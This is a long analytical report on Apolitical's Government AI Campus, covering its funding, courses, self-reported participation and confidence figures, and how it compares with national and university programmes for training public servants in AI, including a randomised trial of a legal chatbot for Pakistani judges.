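# Apolitical and government capacity on AI: reach, results and limits

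## Apolitical and its Government AI Campus

Apolitical is a London company that runs an online learning platform and professional network for public servants. Robyn Scott and Lisa Witter founded it in 2015, and Scott is its chief executive. Since July 2023 the company has offered the Government AI Campus (the Campus), a free programme of courses, events and online tools about artificial intelligence for people who work in government in any country. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation have funded it from the start. In May 2026 Apolitical reported that the Campus had trained 500,000 people. It is harder to find out how much their governments have improved at using or governing AI than how many people signed up.

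### The company and its income

Apolitical is a private limited company incorporated on 6 October 2015, according to *Company Overview for APOLITICAL GROUP LIMITED (09812036)*, its entry in the UK's official company register at Companies House. Endole's *Apolitical Group Limited*, a digest of registry filings, lists 74 shareholders. Some journalists have mistaken the company for a charity, and a June 2024 news story that Nordot reposted calls it a "not-for-profit organisation". The confusion may come from the Apolitical Foundation, a separate body that has both founders among its directors and for which Endole lists no shareholders.

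Apolitical raised £5 million in venture capital in March 2022, in a Series A round (usually a start-up's first large round of outside investment) led by Systemiq Capital and Perivoli Innovations. Both lead investors wanted governments to learn about climate policy rather than AI, and the technology news site Sifted covered the deal as a climate story. At that point, 150,000 public servants used the platform, which was free to join and let them swap advice through articles and question-and-answer pages. Apolitical made its money from its own short courses.

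CompanyTrack's *APOLITICAL GROUP LIMITED* records further investment in September 2025, through a share issue of about £3.92 million. It lists an investment company, Om Elite Assets Investments Limited, as the largest shareholder with 17.0%, just ahead of Scott with 16.9%. The business is still small, with 47 employees, £4.05 million in the bank and net assets of £233,000 at the end of 2024, according to Endole. Its accounts omit turnover, so they do not show how much of its income comes from governments and how much from grants.

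Apolitical has changed what it sells since 2022. Its home page now leads with Futura, an AI platform that is supposed to show a government where AI would make the most difference and then train staff accordingly, and with "Academies", sets of courses tailored to and branded for one organisation. Apolitical still charges for some individual courses. *Courses*, its catalogue, marks those on climate finance, change management and quantum computing as "Premium", while every course on AI is free.

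The Campus is a grant-funded product inside a commercial company, and the officials who use it work for the governments that Apolitical hopes to sell to. The company therefore has a business reason, on top of its stated mission, to present the programme as a success. That matters because most of the published figures are its own, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### From 10,000 learners to a million

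The Rockefeller Foundation's grant record, *Apolitical*, lists $220,000 for the twelve months from 30 June 2023 to design and distribute a training programme on AI fundamentals for public servants. Apolitical's page for the introductory course describes a programme to prepare 10,000 policymakers. By the company's count, the pilot exceeded that goal, training 13,000 people.

Google.org then gave $5 million, as Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* reported on 18 June 2024. The target rose a hundredfold, to one million government workers within two years. Apolitical said in its announcement that the money would fund five new courses, briefings for senior decision-makers, a "thought leadership series", new tools, and versions of the material for particular countries, with local case studies and translation into ten languages.

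The grant comes to five dollars for each of the million people in the target, which is enough for online courses that people take alone and very little else. Apolitical has also described the target in different ways. The headline in its news log uses "train", the announcement uses "reach", and Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), a report on the first two years, refers to preparing people "for the age of AI". A visit to a web page is enough to reach someone, but training takes more, so a programme could reach a million people while training far fewer.

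The 500,000 that the company announced in May 2026 is half the goal, with about a month of the two years left. The same notice, in Apolitical's *News* (2026), dates the launch of the Campus "in 12 languages" to less than a year earlier. That must mean the multilingual edition, since the programme was nearly three years old. In February 2026, Google.org added another $2 million for two AI-powered tools: the Government AI Navigator, a library of case studies, and PolicyNova (Apolitical, 2026), a research assistant for officials in the early stages of writing policy.

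### What a learner gets

Most people will first use the Campus through its introductory course, "Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government". The course has short, self-paced lessons, takes between three hours 35 minutes and four hours, and assumes no technical knowledge. By the end, learners should be able to define AI and its limits, recognise its main benefits and risks in the public sector, spot places where it might help, and discuss how to use it responsibly. The examples come from government work. One learner, a data specialist in the United Arab Emirates, remembered a case about Dubai Health using AI to detect diabetes.

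By July 2025 the Campus had four courses, which Apolitical sorts by level.

| Course | Level | Launched | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government | Awareness | September 2023 | Experts from government and academia; Keegan McBride, formerly of the Oxford Internet Institute (reviewer) |
| AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | Practitioner | August 2024 | Stanford Online |
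| AI Leadership in Government | Leadership | April 2025 | T. Alexander Puutio, a writer on AI and leadership; Leonardo Quattrucci of Sciences Po (reviewer) |
| AI and the Future of Healthcare Systems | Practitioner | April 2025 | SDA Bocconi School of Management |

The fundamentals course has the most academic content. It uses lectures by Stanford faculty and by fellows of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which presents the course as a joint product with Apolitical. Learners begin with how the technology works and what can go wrong with it. They then study current AI regulation and how it might change, so this course comes closest to the work of a regulator. The course then covers "human-centred AI", a framework for judging a system by its effects on people, and case studies from several sectors. Apolitical's aims for the course include explaining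 the technology behind AI and analysing its risks to trust, fairness, privacy and ethics. Apolitical now classes it as practitioner-level, for people who already know the basics, but at launch offered it to public servants "at all levels".

The leadership course focuses more on people than on technology. It is for senior civil servants who want to build "the human and cultural foundations for AI adoption", according to *AI leadership in government*, a listing on the website of the United Nations programme AI for Good. The health course covers the main medical applications of AI and the ethical, regulatory and practical problems of introducing them.

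Apolitical has added three more courses to the catalogue since July 2025. "Effective Prompt Engineering for Public Servants" is the most practical. Apolitical says learners write instructions for a generative AI tool (software that produces text or images on request), evaluate the results and refine the instructions, with exercises and quizzes. "AI and Climate" draws on teaching from Stanford's school of sustainability. "Smarter Procurement with AI", as Apolitical outlines it, covers using AI to make public purchasing in general quicker and more effective, including the legal and ethical risks. Despite its title, it is not about buying AI systems, which is one of the main ways a government can set conditions for the companies that make them.

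Learners who finish a course earn a certificate. They can also ask questions of an AI course assistant, a chatbot that explains and recaps the material. Governments can offer the courses on their own training platforms, as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates have arranged to do, so a learner may never visit Apolitical's website.

Besides its courses, Apolitical offers the AI Readiness Check, an online self-assessment that takes about six minutes. Users answer as a leader, as an "implementer" who helps deliver AI projects, or as an ordinary user of AI tools, and receive recommendations drawn from nearly 100 resources. For leaders, it checks for gaps across the whole organisation, from strategy to culture to policies. (Apolitical dates the launch to January 2025 in its report and to 12 March 2024 in its news log. The year in the log is almost certainly a mistake for 2025, because the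 next day's entry has Chris Ferguson working as a vice-president, and the company announced his appointment only in December 2024.) The World Bank is using the check's list of competencies in a project with the European Commission on digital skills for Romania's civil servants. An obvious weakness of the check as a measurement is that people grade themselves.

The community is an online forum called AI in Government. In one post, an official working on electronic justice in Ukraine asked whether others had practical experience of AI tools for courts, including tools to detect anomalies in the automatic assignment of cases to judges. A colleague abroad might well be able to answer such a question, which a short course is unlikely to cover.

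The Government AI 100 is a list of officials whom Apolitical regards as leaders in adopting AI, building skills or regulating the technology. It first came out in December 2024, with a new edition in January 2026. The company has published interviews with some of the people on it. Officials can use the list to find people to look up, and it connects Apolitical to a hundred influential people in its market.

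The newest tool, the Government AI Navigator, opened on 8 July 2026 with about 300 government AI projects, on subjects including translation, traffic and monsoon prediction. Officials can search them by sector, place and scale and contact the person behind each one. Apolitical (2026) says the projects span more than 50 countries; GovInsider's *AI Navigator helps public officers find global government projects* reported 40. Officials write up their own projects, with AI helping to complete the submission, and Apolitical's head of research, Ula Rutkowska, told GovInsider that they can publish failures too. If they do, the Navigator could save other governments much wasted effort. But officials have few incentives to publicise a failed project under their own name, and readers get only the owner's account, with no independent assessment. Rutkowska said the tool's advisers often found the contact's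 name the most valuable line in a case study, which seems right.

### Three kinds of state capacity

State capacity on AI is a government's ability to use AI well, to oversee its own use of AI, and to regulate the companies that develop it. *AI for Government*, a course from the United Nations Development Programme, instead treats government as a regulator, a user and an "enabler" that promotes skills and partnerships, so a training programme would itself count as enabling. This scheme is less useful for judging the Campus because it has no separate place for a government checking its own systems. Such checks differ from regulating companies because a department can order its staff to hand over the records of an algorithm it runs, while a regulator may have no such access to a private developer's system and may know much less about it than the company does.

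Using AI well is a skill for everyday work. For example, a caseworker might ask a chatbot to draft a letter explaining why the office has refused a claim. The caseworker has to know which personal details may go into the tool, give it the right facts, and check that the draft states the true reason for the refusal and the correct appeal deadline. Very many officials need this skill, and a few hours of instruction could plausibly teach a useful part of it.

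Overseeing the government's own use of AI takes different people. If a department audits an algorithm that flags suspicious benefit claims, somebody must collect past decisions, compare error rates between groups of claimants, find out what happened to those flagged wrongly, and have the authority to switch the algorithm off. This requires statisticians, lawyers, and managers who know enough to ask for an audit in the first place. General training might well help the managers. Apolitical took a step towards this kind of work in August 2026, when it and India's Capacity Building Commission, a body responsible for civil service training, set out to define good AI governance for officials and their institutions.

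AI developers are hardest to regulate when they build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term covers new systems every few months. Frontier AI risk is the possibility that these systems cause severe harm, either because people misuse them, for example in cyberattacks or to make weapons, or because humans lose control of them. A regulator that wants to test a frontier model has to get access to it, work out what an attacker could do with it, try to break the developer's safeguards, and decide what to require if they fail. This takes specialist engineers, a lot of computing power and a law that obliges the company to cooperate.

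The number of officials trained therefore means something different in each case. Half a million officials who could handle the caseworker's letter properly would be a real gain in capacity, since about that many do this kind of work. For the benefits audit, it matters more which officials took the training and whether they have any say over the algorithm. The regulator needs a few people with rare skills, and general courses can help mainly by teaching ministers' advisers and senior officials why such people are worth hiring.

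## Participation figures and what participants report

Apolitical publishes counts of participants and some participants' survey answers. It has not published any test of whether officials who took its courses can now handle the caseworker's letter. The counts are hard to interpret because Apolitical has counted different things at different times.

### Visitors, enrolments and completions

In July 2025, two years after the launch, Apolitical put the size of the Campus at 100,000 public servants. According to a footnote in Apolitical's report on those two years, this figure included everyone who had visited the site and used the Campus's own tools or content, so a person who only spent six minutes on the AI Readiness Check would count. Just over 62,000 people had signed up for a course. Apolitical gave no overall figure for how many finished one.

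Even the 62,000 figure is a little puzzling. By then the United Arab Emirates had made the introductory course compulsory for 54,000 federal staff, and the pilot had already trained 13,000 people, for a total of 67,000. Presumably some of the Emirati staff had yet to enrol, or Apolitical left out some of those who enrolled on their government's own platform.

Apolitical (2026) reported that 500,000 people in 163 countries had been trained by May 2026, but gave no footnote explaining who counts. The headline in Apolitical's news log describes the same people as still "training". The company also uses different verbs for individual countries, saying that Rwandans have "completed" the introductory course and that Indians "have taken" it. If the 500,000 figure counts people in roughly the same way as the earlier figure of 100,000, the Campus grew fivefold in ten months. If "trained" means having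 completed a course, growth was faster, since at most about 62,000 people can have finished one by July 2025.

The same announcement moved the deadline for reaching one million people from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. By early December, Apolitical had not announced that it had reached that number. To meet the new deadline, it would have had to add about 67,000 people a month after May, compared with fewer than 40,000 a month over the previous ten months. One more large country with a compulsory course could make up the difference.

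Apolitical has put the number of civil servants worldwide at 200 million. Half a million is 0.25% of them, so any effect on governments must be confined to a few places where many people, or people with enough influence, took the course.

### Where the half million are

Two countries account for about 60% of the total. Rwanda has the larger share. Two ministries there made the introductory course compulsory for the entire public service, and by Apolitical's count nearly 200,000 people have completed it. At least 76% of them are frontline workers, a term Apolitical does not define but which usually covers people such as teachers, nurses and police officers. At most 48,000 of those who completed the course therefore hold other public jobs, including everyone who writes policy, buys software or supervises the people who do. Frontline staff are a sensible audience for a course on using AI, but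 few of them will ever audit an algorithm.

Rwandan sources confirm the mandate but not the participation figure. *The AI skills gap*, a column in the national newspaper The New Times, says the ICT ministry (MINICT) had just made AI training mandatory for all civil servants, but does not name Apolitical. *Minister Nkulikiyinka Presents Rwanda’s Vision on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Ministry of Public Service and Labour (MIFOTRA), lists AI training for public servants among the country's initiatives, also without a figure. MINICT's newsletter for the last four months of 2025, *TechHubChronicles* (2026), does not mention the course, though the mandate may have come later. MINICT's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* describes an agreement with the AI company Anthropic that also includes AI literacy training for public servants, so a Rwandan official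 who mentions "AI training" may not mean Apolitical's course.

India's 100,000 learners came through iGOT Karmayogi, the state's online training platform. A version of the course customised for India opened there in June 2025, with a potential audience of 31 million public servants, according to Apolitical (2025). Eleven months later, about one in 310 of them had taken it. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in July 2026 that the platform had 17 million users and 218 courses on AI and emerging technologies, which learners had completed more than 33 million times. Apolitical's learners would make up about 0.3% of those completions. The Campus therefore provides a very small part of India's training for officials, although India accounts for a very large share of the Campus's learners. Apolitical's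 course competes with courses from some of the country's best universities. Tea Board's *Indicative List of AI courses* (2026), a government list of suggested courses on the platform, includes entries from the Indian Institute of Science and two of the Indian Institutes of Technology, one of them under an hour long. Neither the newspaper report nor the Capacity Building Commission's own account of the wider training scheme gives a figure for Apolitical's course.

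Apolitical has given a completion rate only for the UAE, where the federal human resources authority put the introductory course on Jahiz, its digital training platform. *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory*, Apolitical's profile of an official who works on the scheme, reports that 50.5% of those enrolled had finished the course after two months. If all 54,000 staff had enrolled, that would be about 27,000 people. The rate is respectable for two months but would be rather low as a final figure, since the course was compulsory and takes about four hours. The May 2026 announcement repeats that the UAE requires the course but does not update the figure.

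Subtracting Rwanda, India and the UAE leaves about 150,000 to 175,000 learners in 160 countries, or about a thousand per country. Most of them are probably volunteers, so it matters a great deal whether "trained" means enrolled or finished. Of 230,000 people who enrolled in four free AI courses that the Indian government opened to the public in July 2025, only about 13% had earned a certificate, according to Telecomlive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. Indian officials considered this normal for free online courses. If the Campus's volunteers finish at the same rate, and if Apolitical counts everyone who enrols, only about 20,000 of them have completed a course. Either assumption could be wrong, and Apolitical could resolve the uncertainty by publishing completion figures.

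Brazil and Nigeria are large countries with official partnerships but no published results. Brazil's National School of Public Administration agreed to adapt a set of Campus courses, translate them into Portuguese and offer them on a platform open to the whole public sector. It also planned to launch the course on AI and climate at its innovation week in September 2025. Apolitical did not mention Brazil in its May 2026 list of leading government partners.

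Nigeria's communications ministry and Google launched the Campus in October 2025 (Amonimo, 2025, *Google Partners With Nigeria to Train Civil Servants in AI Skills*). The organisers promised to train "thousands" of officials, but no participation figures have followed. Techpoint Africa wrote in *Nigerian civil servants to receive AI training through Google and Apolitical partnership* that the real test would be whether officials used the training and whether government measurably improved.

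Some of the smaller partnerships may have a large effect for their size. Apolitical gave 200 free licences to a Ukrainian programme for "chief digital transformation officers", who are responsible for introducing digital systems in their institutions. Two hundred officials are a tiny fraction of the 500,000 total, but they can influence what their departments buy and how they use it.

### What a compulsory course shows

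Apolitical, a company with 47 employees, persuaded two national governments to require its course. Few training providers manage that, and it is the best evidence that the company has influence. A mandate also reaches the officials who most need the basics, who stay away from voluntary courses while enthusiasts sign up.

Completion figures show little about learning. When a ministry requires all its staff to finish a course, completions measure compliance. A nurse who clicks through to the end counts the same as one who reads every lesson carefully. The courses include assessments, according to iAfrica's report on the Nigerian launch, but Apolitical has not published the results. Average scores on even a simple quiz, taken before and after the course, would be more informative than a higher completion count.

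Mandates also offered an unusually good opportunity to test whether the training improves people's work. A ministry that has to train everyone could randomly choose half its departments to start three months before the rest, and compare how well the two groups work during those three months. Apolitical has not reported any such comparison from Rwanda or the UAE.

### Confidence, effectiveness and relevance

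The figures on confidence and effectiveness are self-reported. According to the May 2026 announcement, 75% of public servants on the Campus reported being more confident in using AI tools and techniques, 84% agreed that the Campus had made them more effective in their jobs, and 87% agreed that the training was relevant to their daily work. Apolitical reports just over 10,000 responses to each of the last two questions but gives no number for the first.

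The 10,000 learners who responded are 2% of 500,000, and Apolitical has not explained how it chose whom to ask or how many declined. If it had picked 10,000 learners at random and all had answered, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But people who liked a course are more likely to fill in a form about it, and those who gave up halfway may never have seen the form. The other 98% may well differ from the people who answered, and collecting more responses in the same way would not fix that.

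The learners Apolitical has profiled show how selection works. Meera Alshamsi, the Emirati data specialist who remembered the diabetes example, was already taking a master's degree in AI. Tommaso Emanuelli, an adviser to Turin's order of pharmacists, had training in machine learning and was using AI in a pharmacy. Iason Foscolos, a Belgian official, had led AI projects. They all speak warmly of the Campus, and there is no reason to doubt them, but they gained most of their skills elsewhere.

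There is also no comparison group. Between 2024 and 2026, AI tools became much better and far more people used them, so the 75% must include officials who would have gained confidence without the course. Only a comparison with similar officials who did not take it could show how many.

Confidence is also not the same as skill. A caseworker who has become more confident with a chatbot may draft letters faster but check the appeal deadline less often. Scott has argued that confidence leads to use, and that more responsible use leads to better services. In support, Apolitical reports from more than 4,500 responses that confident officials use AI more often and find more valuable applications for it. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people tend to become confident with tools they use every day. It also doesn't show that the extra use is responsible.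 Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, on the American training programme InnovateUS, calls gains in confidence encouraging but treats the effect on everyday work as an open question.

Apolitical's success stories have further problems. One in the 2025 report is about Edward Kipkalya, a Kenyan with a background in software engineering who took the AI fundamentals course and then ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take their jobs. In the headline, Kipkalya estimates that "at least half" of them changed their perspective, but the text below gives the figure as 40%. The story does not give the number of people who attended, how anyone measured their views, or whether the change lasted. Even if the estimate is right, it shows that some people became more optimistic about AI, not that they could use it. The May 2026 announcement quotes Kipkalya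 again, as "a public servant and youth leader", but the 2025 report lists Kipkalya as a partnerships officer at a foundation.

The discrepancy between a half and 40% is small, but the same report contains another. A chart shows 72% of government leaders running AI pilots or planning to within a year, but the figure in the text is "nearly two-thirds". Errors like these suggest a lack of careful checking rather than an attempt to mislead, since the second one understates the finding.

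### What the polls found

Apolitical regularly polls public servants on the Campus about how they use AI. Its surveys from 2024 and 2025 are the main evidence for its claim that training has fallen behind use.

| Share of respondents who | June 2024 (592 people) | July 2025 (304 people) |
|---|---|---|
| use generative AI at work | 59% | 82% |
| have received guidance on using AI | 35% | 51% |
| have received AI training | 15% | 25% |

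The gap between use and training grew from 44 percentage points to 57, but training improved slightly relative to the number of users, from about one trained person for every four users in 2024 to three for every ten in 2025. Whether things got better or worse depends on whether the number of untrained users matters more than their share.

Neither sample represents public servants in general. The first was a survey and the second a poll of Apolitical's online community, so the two groups may also differ from each other. Results depend heavily on which jobs the respondents hold. The 2025 report cites a Stanford survey in which 71% of public servants in higher education used AI, compared with 9% of social workers.

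The training figure is also odd because these people were engaged with an AI training programme, yet three-quarters of them said they had received no AI training. Some may have taken the question to mean training from their employer. If not, the figure shows that a programme can reach people without training them. In another poll, of 625 community members in January 2025, 39% chose training as what they most needed to feel confident about AI and 29% chose guidelines, but members of a training platform are likely to want training.

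### The AI Readiness Check

The readiness check has a much larger sample. Officials had submitted nearly 9,000 checks by May 2026, and Apolitical calls the result the largest global dataset on government AI capability. How many countries it covers is uncertain. According to the July 2025 report, more than 4,000 people from over 100 countries had taken the check. Apolitical (2026), in a February summary of all of 2025, reports 5,000 people from 26 countries. The number of countries can't have fallen as more people took part, so one figure is wrong or the two count different things.

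Apolitical (2026) reported that 76% of public servants use generative AI, based on the nearly 5,000 checks completed in 2025. This is somewhat below the 82% in the smaller poll. Among the implementers who deliver AI projects, only 26% were familiar with any framework for ethical AI. These staff would have to notice if a benefits algorithm treated one group of claimants unfairly, so the finding bears directly on a government's ability to oversee its own systems. Knowing a framework doesn't guarantee good oversight, but someone who has never come across one probably hasn't been taught much about what to look for.

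The decline in this measure is harder to believe. Apolitical (2025) put the figure at 32% in June 2025, when 92% of implementers were experimenting with AI and 37% had a learning plan. Apolitical had about 4,000 checks by then and gained roughly 1,000 more by the end of the year. If implementers were equally common among early and late users, the overall figure could have fallen to 26% only if almost none of the later implementers knew a framework. It is more likely that a different mix of people took the check or that Apolitical changed how it analysed the answers, so the drop is not good evidence that officials' knowledge of AI ethics declined in 2025.

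Most leaders said their organisation was piloting AI or soon would be, but fewer said it had prepared for wider use. Of 435 leaders who took the check by June 2025, 72% said their organisation was running pilots or would within a year, 51% said it had plans to expand them, and 49% said it had an AI strategy. In the full-year results, 41% said their organisation had a plan for buying AI systems and 36% said it was preparing its data for AI.

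None of this measures what the Campus achieved. Apolitical presents the check as an entry point, so most people probably take it before they study anything, and the results describe the problem the courses are supposed to solve. Apolitical recommends repeating the check some months after a course to measure progress, but it has not published any before-and-after results.

Other institutions have also found the check useful. The World Bank used the check's competency statements for Romania's civil service, which suggests that specialists outside Apolitical considered them a sound description of what officials should know. This doesn't show whether people who score well can do what the statements describe, and the account of the project comes from Apolitical. The government of South Africa's Western Cape was exploring wider use of the check in 2025. At the Development Academy of the Philippines,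 which trains local governments, Daniel Rosero's team used it to find gaps in its own readiness before advising anyone else.

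## How the Campus compares with national academies and university programmes

Several governments now train their own officials in AI, but so far they have given little more evidence of results than Apolitical has. Their main advantage is that they can teach officials the rules and tools of their own government. The best controlled study of AI training in the public sector suggests that such specific teaching matters a great deal.

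### Three governments

The UK trains its officials through One Big Thing, a yearly campaign in which the whole civil service studies one subject. *All civil servants to get AI training* (Markson, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the next round would be about AI. That round ran from 13 October 2025 to 13 February 2026, according to the campaign's website (UK Civil Service, *One Big Thing*). The organisers asked everyone to take a 60-minute online course, or their own department's version, and then join local activities. Learners started from a departmental page that listed the AI tools they could use and the guidelines for them (UK Civil Service, *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live*, 2025). Before the campaign, only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work.

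The UK course takes about a quarter as long as Apolitical's introduction. All civil servants were invited to take it, but at HMRC, the tax authority, 13.2% of staff had completed the first part around December 2025, with about two months left, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*. By then HMRC had trained 35% of its staff to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Earlier rounds did better. In 2024, when the subject was innovation, 161,152 people finished the online course, by the Cabinet Office's count. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial intelligence skills for all* also lists practitioner courses on machine learning, computer vision and large language models, which, judging by their titles, are more technical than anything in the Campus catalogue. An official who has to audit a benefits algorithm would probably learn more from those courses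 than from any introduction.

Australia has made AI training compulsory for public servants and is also paying for AI tools. Its finance minister announced a plan for the Australian Public Service (APS) in November 2025. The targets in the Australian Government's *AI Plan for the APS* include training everyone in the fundamentals and giving everyone access to generative AI over about 18 months. The Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary budget hearings, puts the cost at A$225.2 million over four years. That includes A$166.4 million for a government AI platform and a secure chatbot, about seven and a half times the A$22.1 million for training and workforce planning.

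Australian agencies have until December 2026 to introduce mandatory training on responsible AI use for all staff. Just over 19,000 people completed the central fundamentals module between July 2025 and March 2026. Agencies may use their own courses instead, so the number trained could be higher. The platform has a practice area where more than 3,900 staff have tried prompts on models from several companies under the government's own policy. Its chatbot, GovAI Chat, has built-in training and began a trial for up to 5,000 people in April 2026.

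New Zealand has a more modest scheme of four self-paced topics for public servants in any role, described in the government's *New training supports safe and practical use of AI*. One topic applies the country's Public Service AI Framework to everyday tasks, and another has learners write prompts, then refine and check the results. Agencies can use the whole series or add parts of it to their existing courses. This spares each agency from writing its own introduction, and Apolitical offers governments much the same benefit.

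### Universities, UNESCO and InnovateUS

Stanford HAI, which helped make the Campus's fundamentals course, also teaches much smaller groups in person. Its Congressional Boot Camp brings staff from both houses of the US Congress to the university for several days of laboratory visits and sessions on subjects such as international security and health care. Its leadership programme, open to officials from any country, combines an online course with a workshop and prepares participants to train their colleagues. Because congressional staff help write the law, teaching a few dozen of them could matter more for regulation than teaching thousands of general learners. Stanford HAI's overview of the programmes gives no participation figures or results.

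UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers an online course with the University of Oxford on AI and digital transformation in government. In Kenya it runs the course with the Kenya School of Government and aims to reach 20,000 officials by 2027, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). The fund, which supports the programme, does not report how many officials have completed the course. UNESCO also held a four-day training in Nairobi in May 2026 for 30 officials from 20 countries. Cecilia Mutua, a Kenyan director of data governance, said the online course laid "the foundation" and the in-person training brought governance "into practice". She is only one satisfied participant, quoted in a news story by the programme's funder, but teaching the basics online and practising them in person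 sounds right.

InnovateUS, an American non-profit programme, is the Campus's closest peer. It has trained more than 250,000 public-sector workers, but that total includes courses in human-centred design and data analysis, so it isn't directly comparable with Apolitical's 500,000. About 90,000 of those workers are in Indiana, Ohio and Washington, DC. According to InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector*, Washington, DC requires its workforce to take the training, and lawyers in the Maryland attorney general's office have their own version.

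InnovateUS has set up a research arm, the Observatory of Public Sector AI, to find out whether the training works. According to the launch notice on The Living Library, the Observatory has data from more than 150,000 public servants and aims to learn which investments in skills lead to better services and stronger government capacity. Its first report came out in October 2026. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, summarising it for Reboot Democracy, write that public servants need support in seeing where AI is relevant to their own work, in building the skills to use it, and in finding out their employer's rules. They leave open whether, beyond the gains in confidence, a caseworker or budget analyst then does the job differently, and whether residents get better results.

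Rainie and Porumbescu also cite a pilot in Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees trained in responsible use of ChatGPT reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. This figure is again self-reported, and it doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. InnovateUS therefore has much the same gap in evidence as Apolitical, but it has publicly made the effect of training on work its next research question.

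| Programme | Learners | Length | Compulsory? | Local rules and tools | Numbers | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Campus (introductory course) | Public servants in any country | About 4 hours | Where a government requires it, as in Rwanda and the UAE | General, with some national versions | 500,000 "trained" across the Campus by May 2026 | Self-reported confidence, effectiveness and relevance |
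| One Big Thing 2025 (UK) | All civil servants | 1 hour, plus local activities | No | Each department's tools and guidelines | 13.2% of HMRC staff had done part one around December 2025 | None reported |
| APS training (Australia) | All staff of the federal public service | Depends on the agency | Yes, by December 2026 | Government policy, with practice on its own platform | 19,000 completions of the central module in nine months | None reported |
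| AI Development Series (New Zealand) | Public servants in any role | Four self-paced topics | Agencies may adopt it | Public Service AI Framework | None reported | None reported |
| Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp | Staff of the US Congress | Several days | No | Policy subjects rather than office tools | None reported | None reported |
| UNESCO–Oxford course in Kenya | Kenyan public officials | Not stated | Not stated | International course, run with the national school | Target of 20,000 by 2027 | None reported |
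| InnovateUS | Mostly US state and city workers | Varies by course | In Washington, DC | Partnerships with states and cities | 250,000, including design and data courses | Confidence after training |

### Global reach and local rules

The Campus is attractive to a government with little money because it is free and ready to use. Australia's A$22.1 million for one country's training and workforce planning is roughly three times the $5 million that Google.org first gave Apolitical for a million learners. The Campus's forum also puts officials in touch with colleagues abroad, which a national academy can't easily do. The forum had more than 30,000 members by May 2026, according to Apolitical (2026).

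Translation is also a strength, though an uneven one. In July 2025, Apolitical (2025) listed eleven languages for the first four courses, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish. The list did not include Hindi or Kinyarwanda, although India and Rwanda now account for most of the learners. Many officials in both countries work in English, but village nurses and primary school teachers may not.

A global course is weakest on the rules that apply in a particular office. Australian guidance lets public servants use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude with information up to a security level called OFFICIAL. A caseworker in Canberra who wants help with a refusal letter must therefore know whether the claimant's file is within that limit. Apolitical can warn all its learners to be careful with personal data, but it can't tell each of them what their own government allows.

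Rainie and Porumbescu also describe a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who, with no AI training, used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and failed to notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. Training in the department's own rules should have prevented the first mistake. The second was a failure to check the output, which a good general course could help prevent in any country.

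Frontline workers seem to need the local part most. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that these workers use generative AI at least as much as other public employees but know less about the rules. Staff mostly use ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and have largely adopted them on their own rather than through their employer. The paper therefore recommends that governments pass on guidance through supervisors, include it in induction, and attach it to the tools. This finding is directly relevant to the Campus's largest group of learners, who are in Rwanda and mostly work on the frontline.

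Governments can combine the two kinds of training, as Apolitical's arrangements with India, the UAE and Brazil show. Local case studies and a translation make a national version easier to follow, but an Indian official also needs to know which tools their ministry has approved and whom to ask before using a new one. A free general course followed by an hour on these points would probably serve most governments better than either alone.

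### What controlled studies found

The strongest evidence comes from Pakistan's courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites the passages it uses, and nine hours of live online classes on using it. Another 180 judges got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

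The type of training made a large difference to how much judges used JudgeGPT. Those who took the targeted course logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts among those who had the chatbot and the general course. Targeted training also led judges to use it more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a chatbot's errors are harder to catch. Ideally, the caseworker would learn much the same habits.

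The general course covered subjects such as machine learning and AI bias, so it resembles the Campus's introduction more than the targeted course does. That is discouraging for Apolitical, since it suggests that officials who learn about AI in general may make little use of the AI tool available to them. But every judge in the trial took one of the two courses, so Mehmood and colleagues can't show whether the general course had any effect by itself.

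The results for judges without the chatbot also show how much the lack of a comparison group weakens the Campus's survey results. Before the trial, about 25% of judges were familiar with large language models. When surveyed about three months after the courses, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The general course may have contributed, but ChatGPT was also spreading quickly at the time.

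The effect on the courts' output is less certain. Court records exist only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where more judges had taken the targeted course with those where fewer had. In the median district, where about 20% of judges were trained, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals did not increase. An AI evaluator rated the later of two opinions by the same judge better in 59% of comparisons for the targeted group and 42% for the group without the chatbot, so the quality of writing does not seem to have fallen as judges worked faster.

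The 6.3% looks too high, however. For a fifth of the judges to raise a whole district's output by that much, each must have resolved almost a third more cases, unless they also sped up their colleagues. Yet they sent JudgeGPT only a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, or about one for every five cases at the usual rate of 115 decisions a month. Such light use is unlikely to have made them a third more productive. The figures on use deserve more weight because they come directly from the random assignment and the chatbot's own logs.

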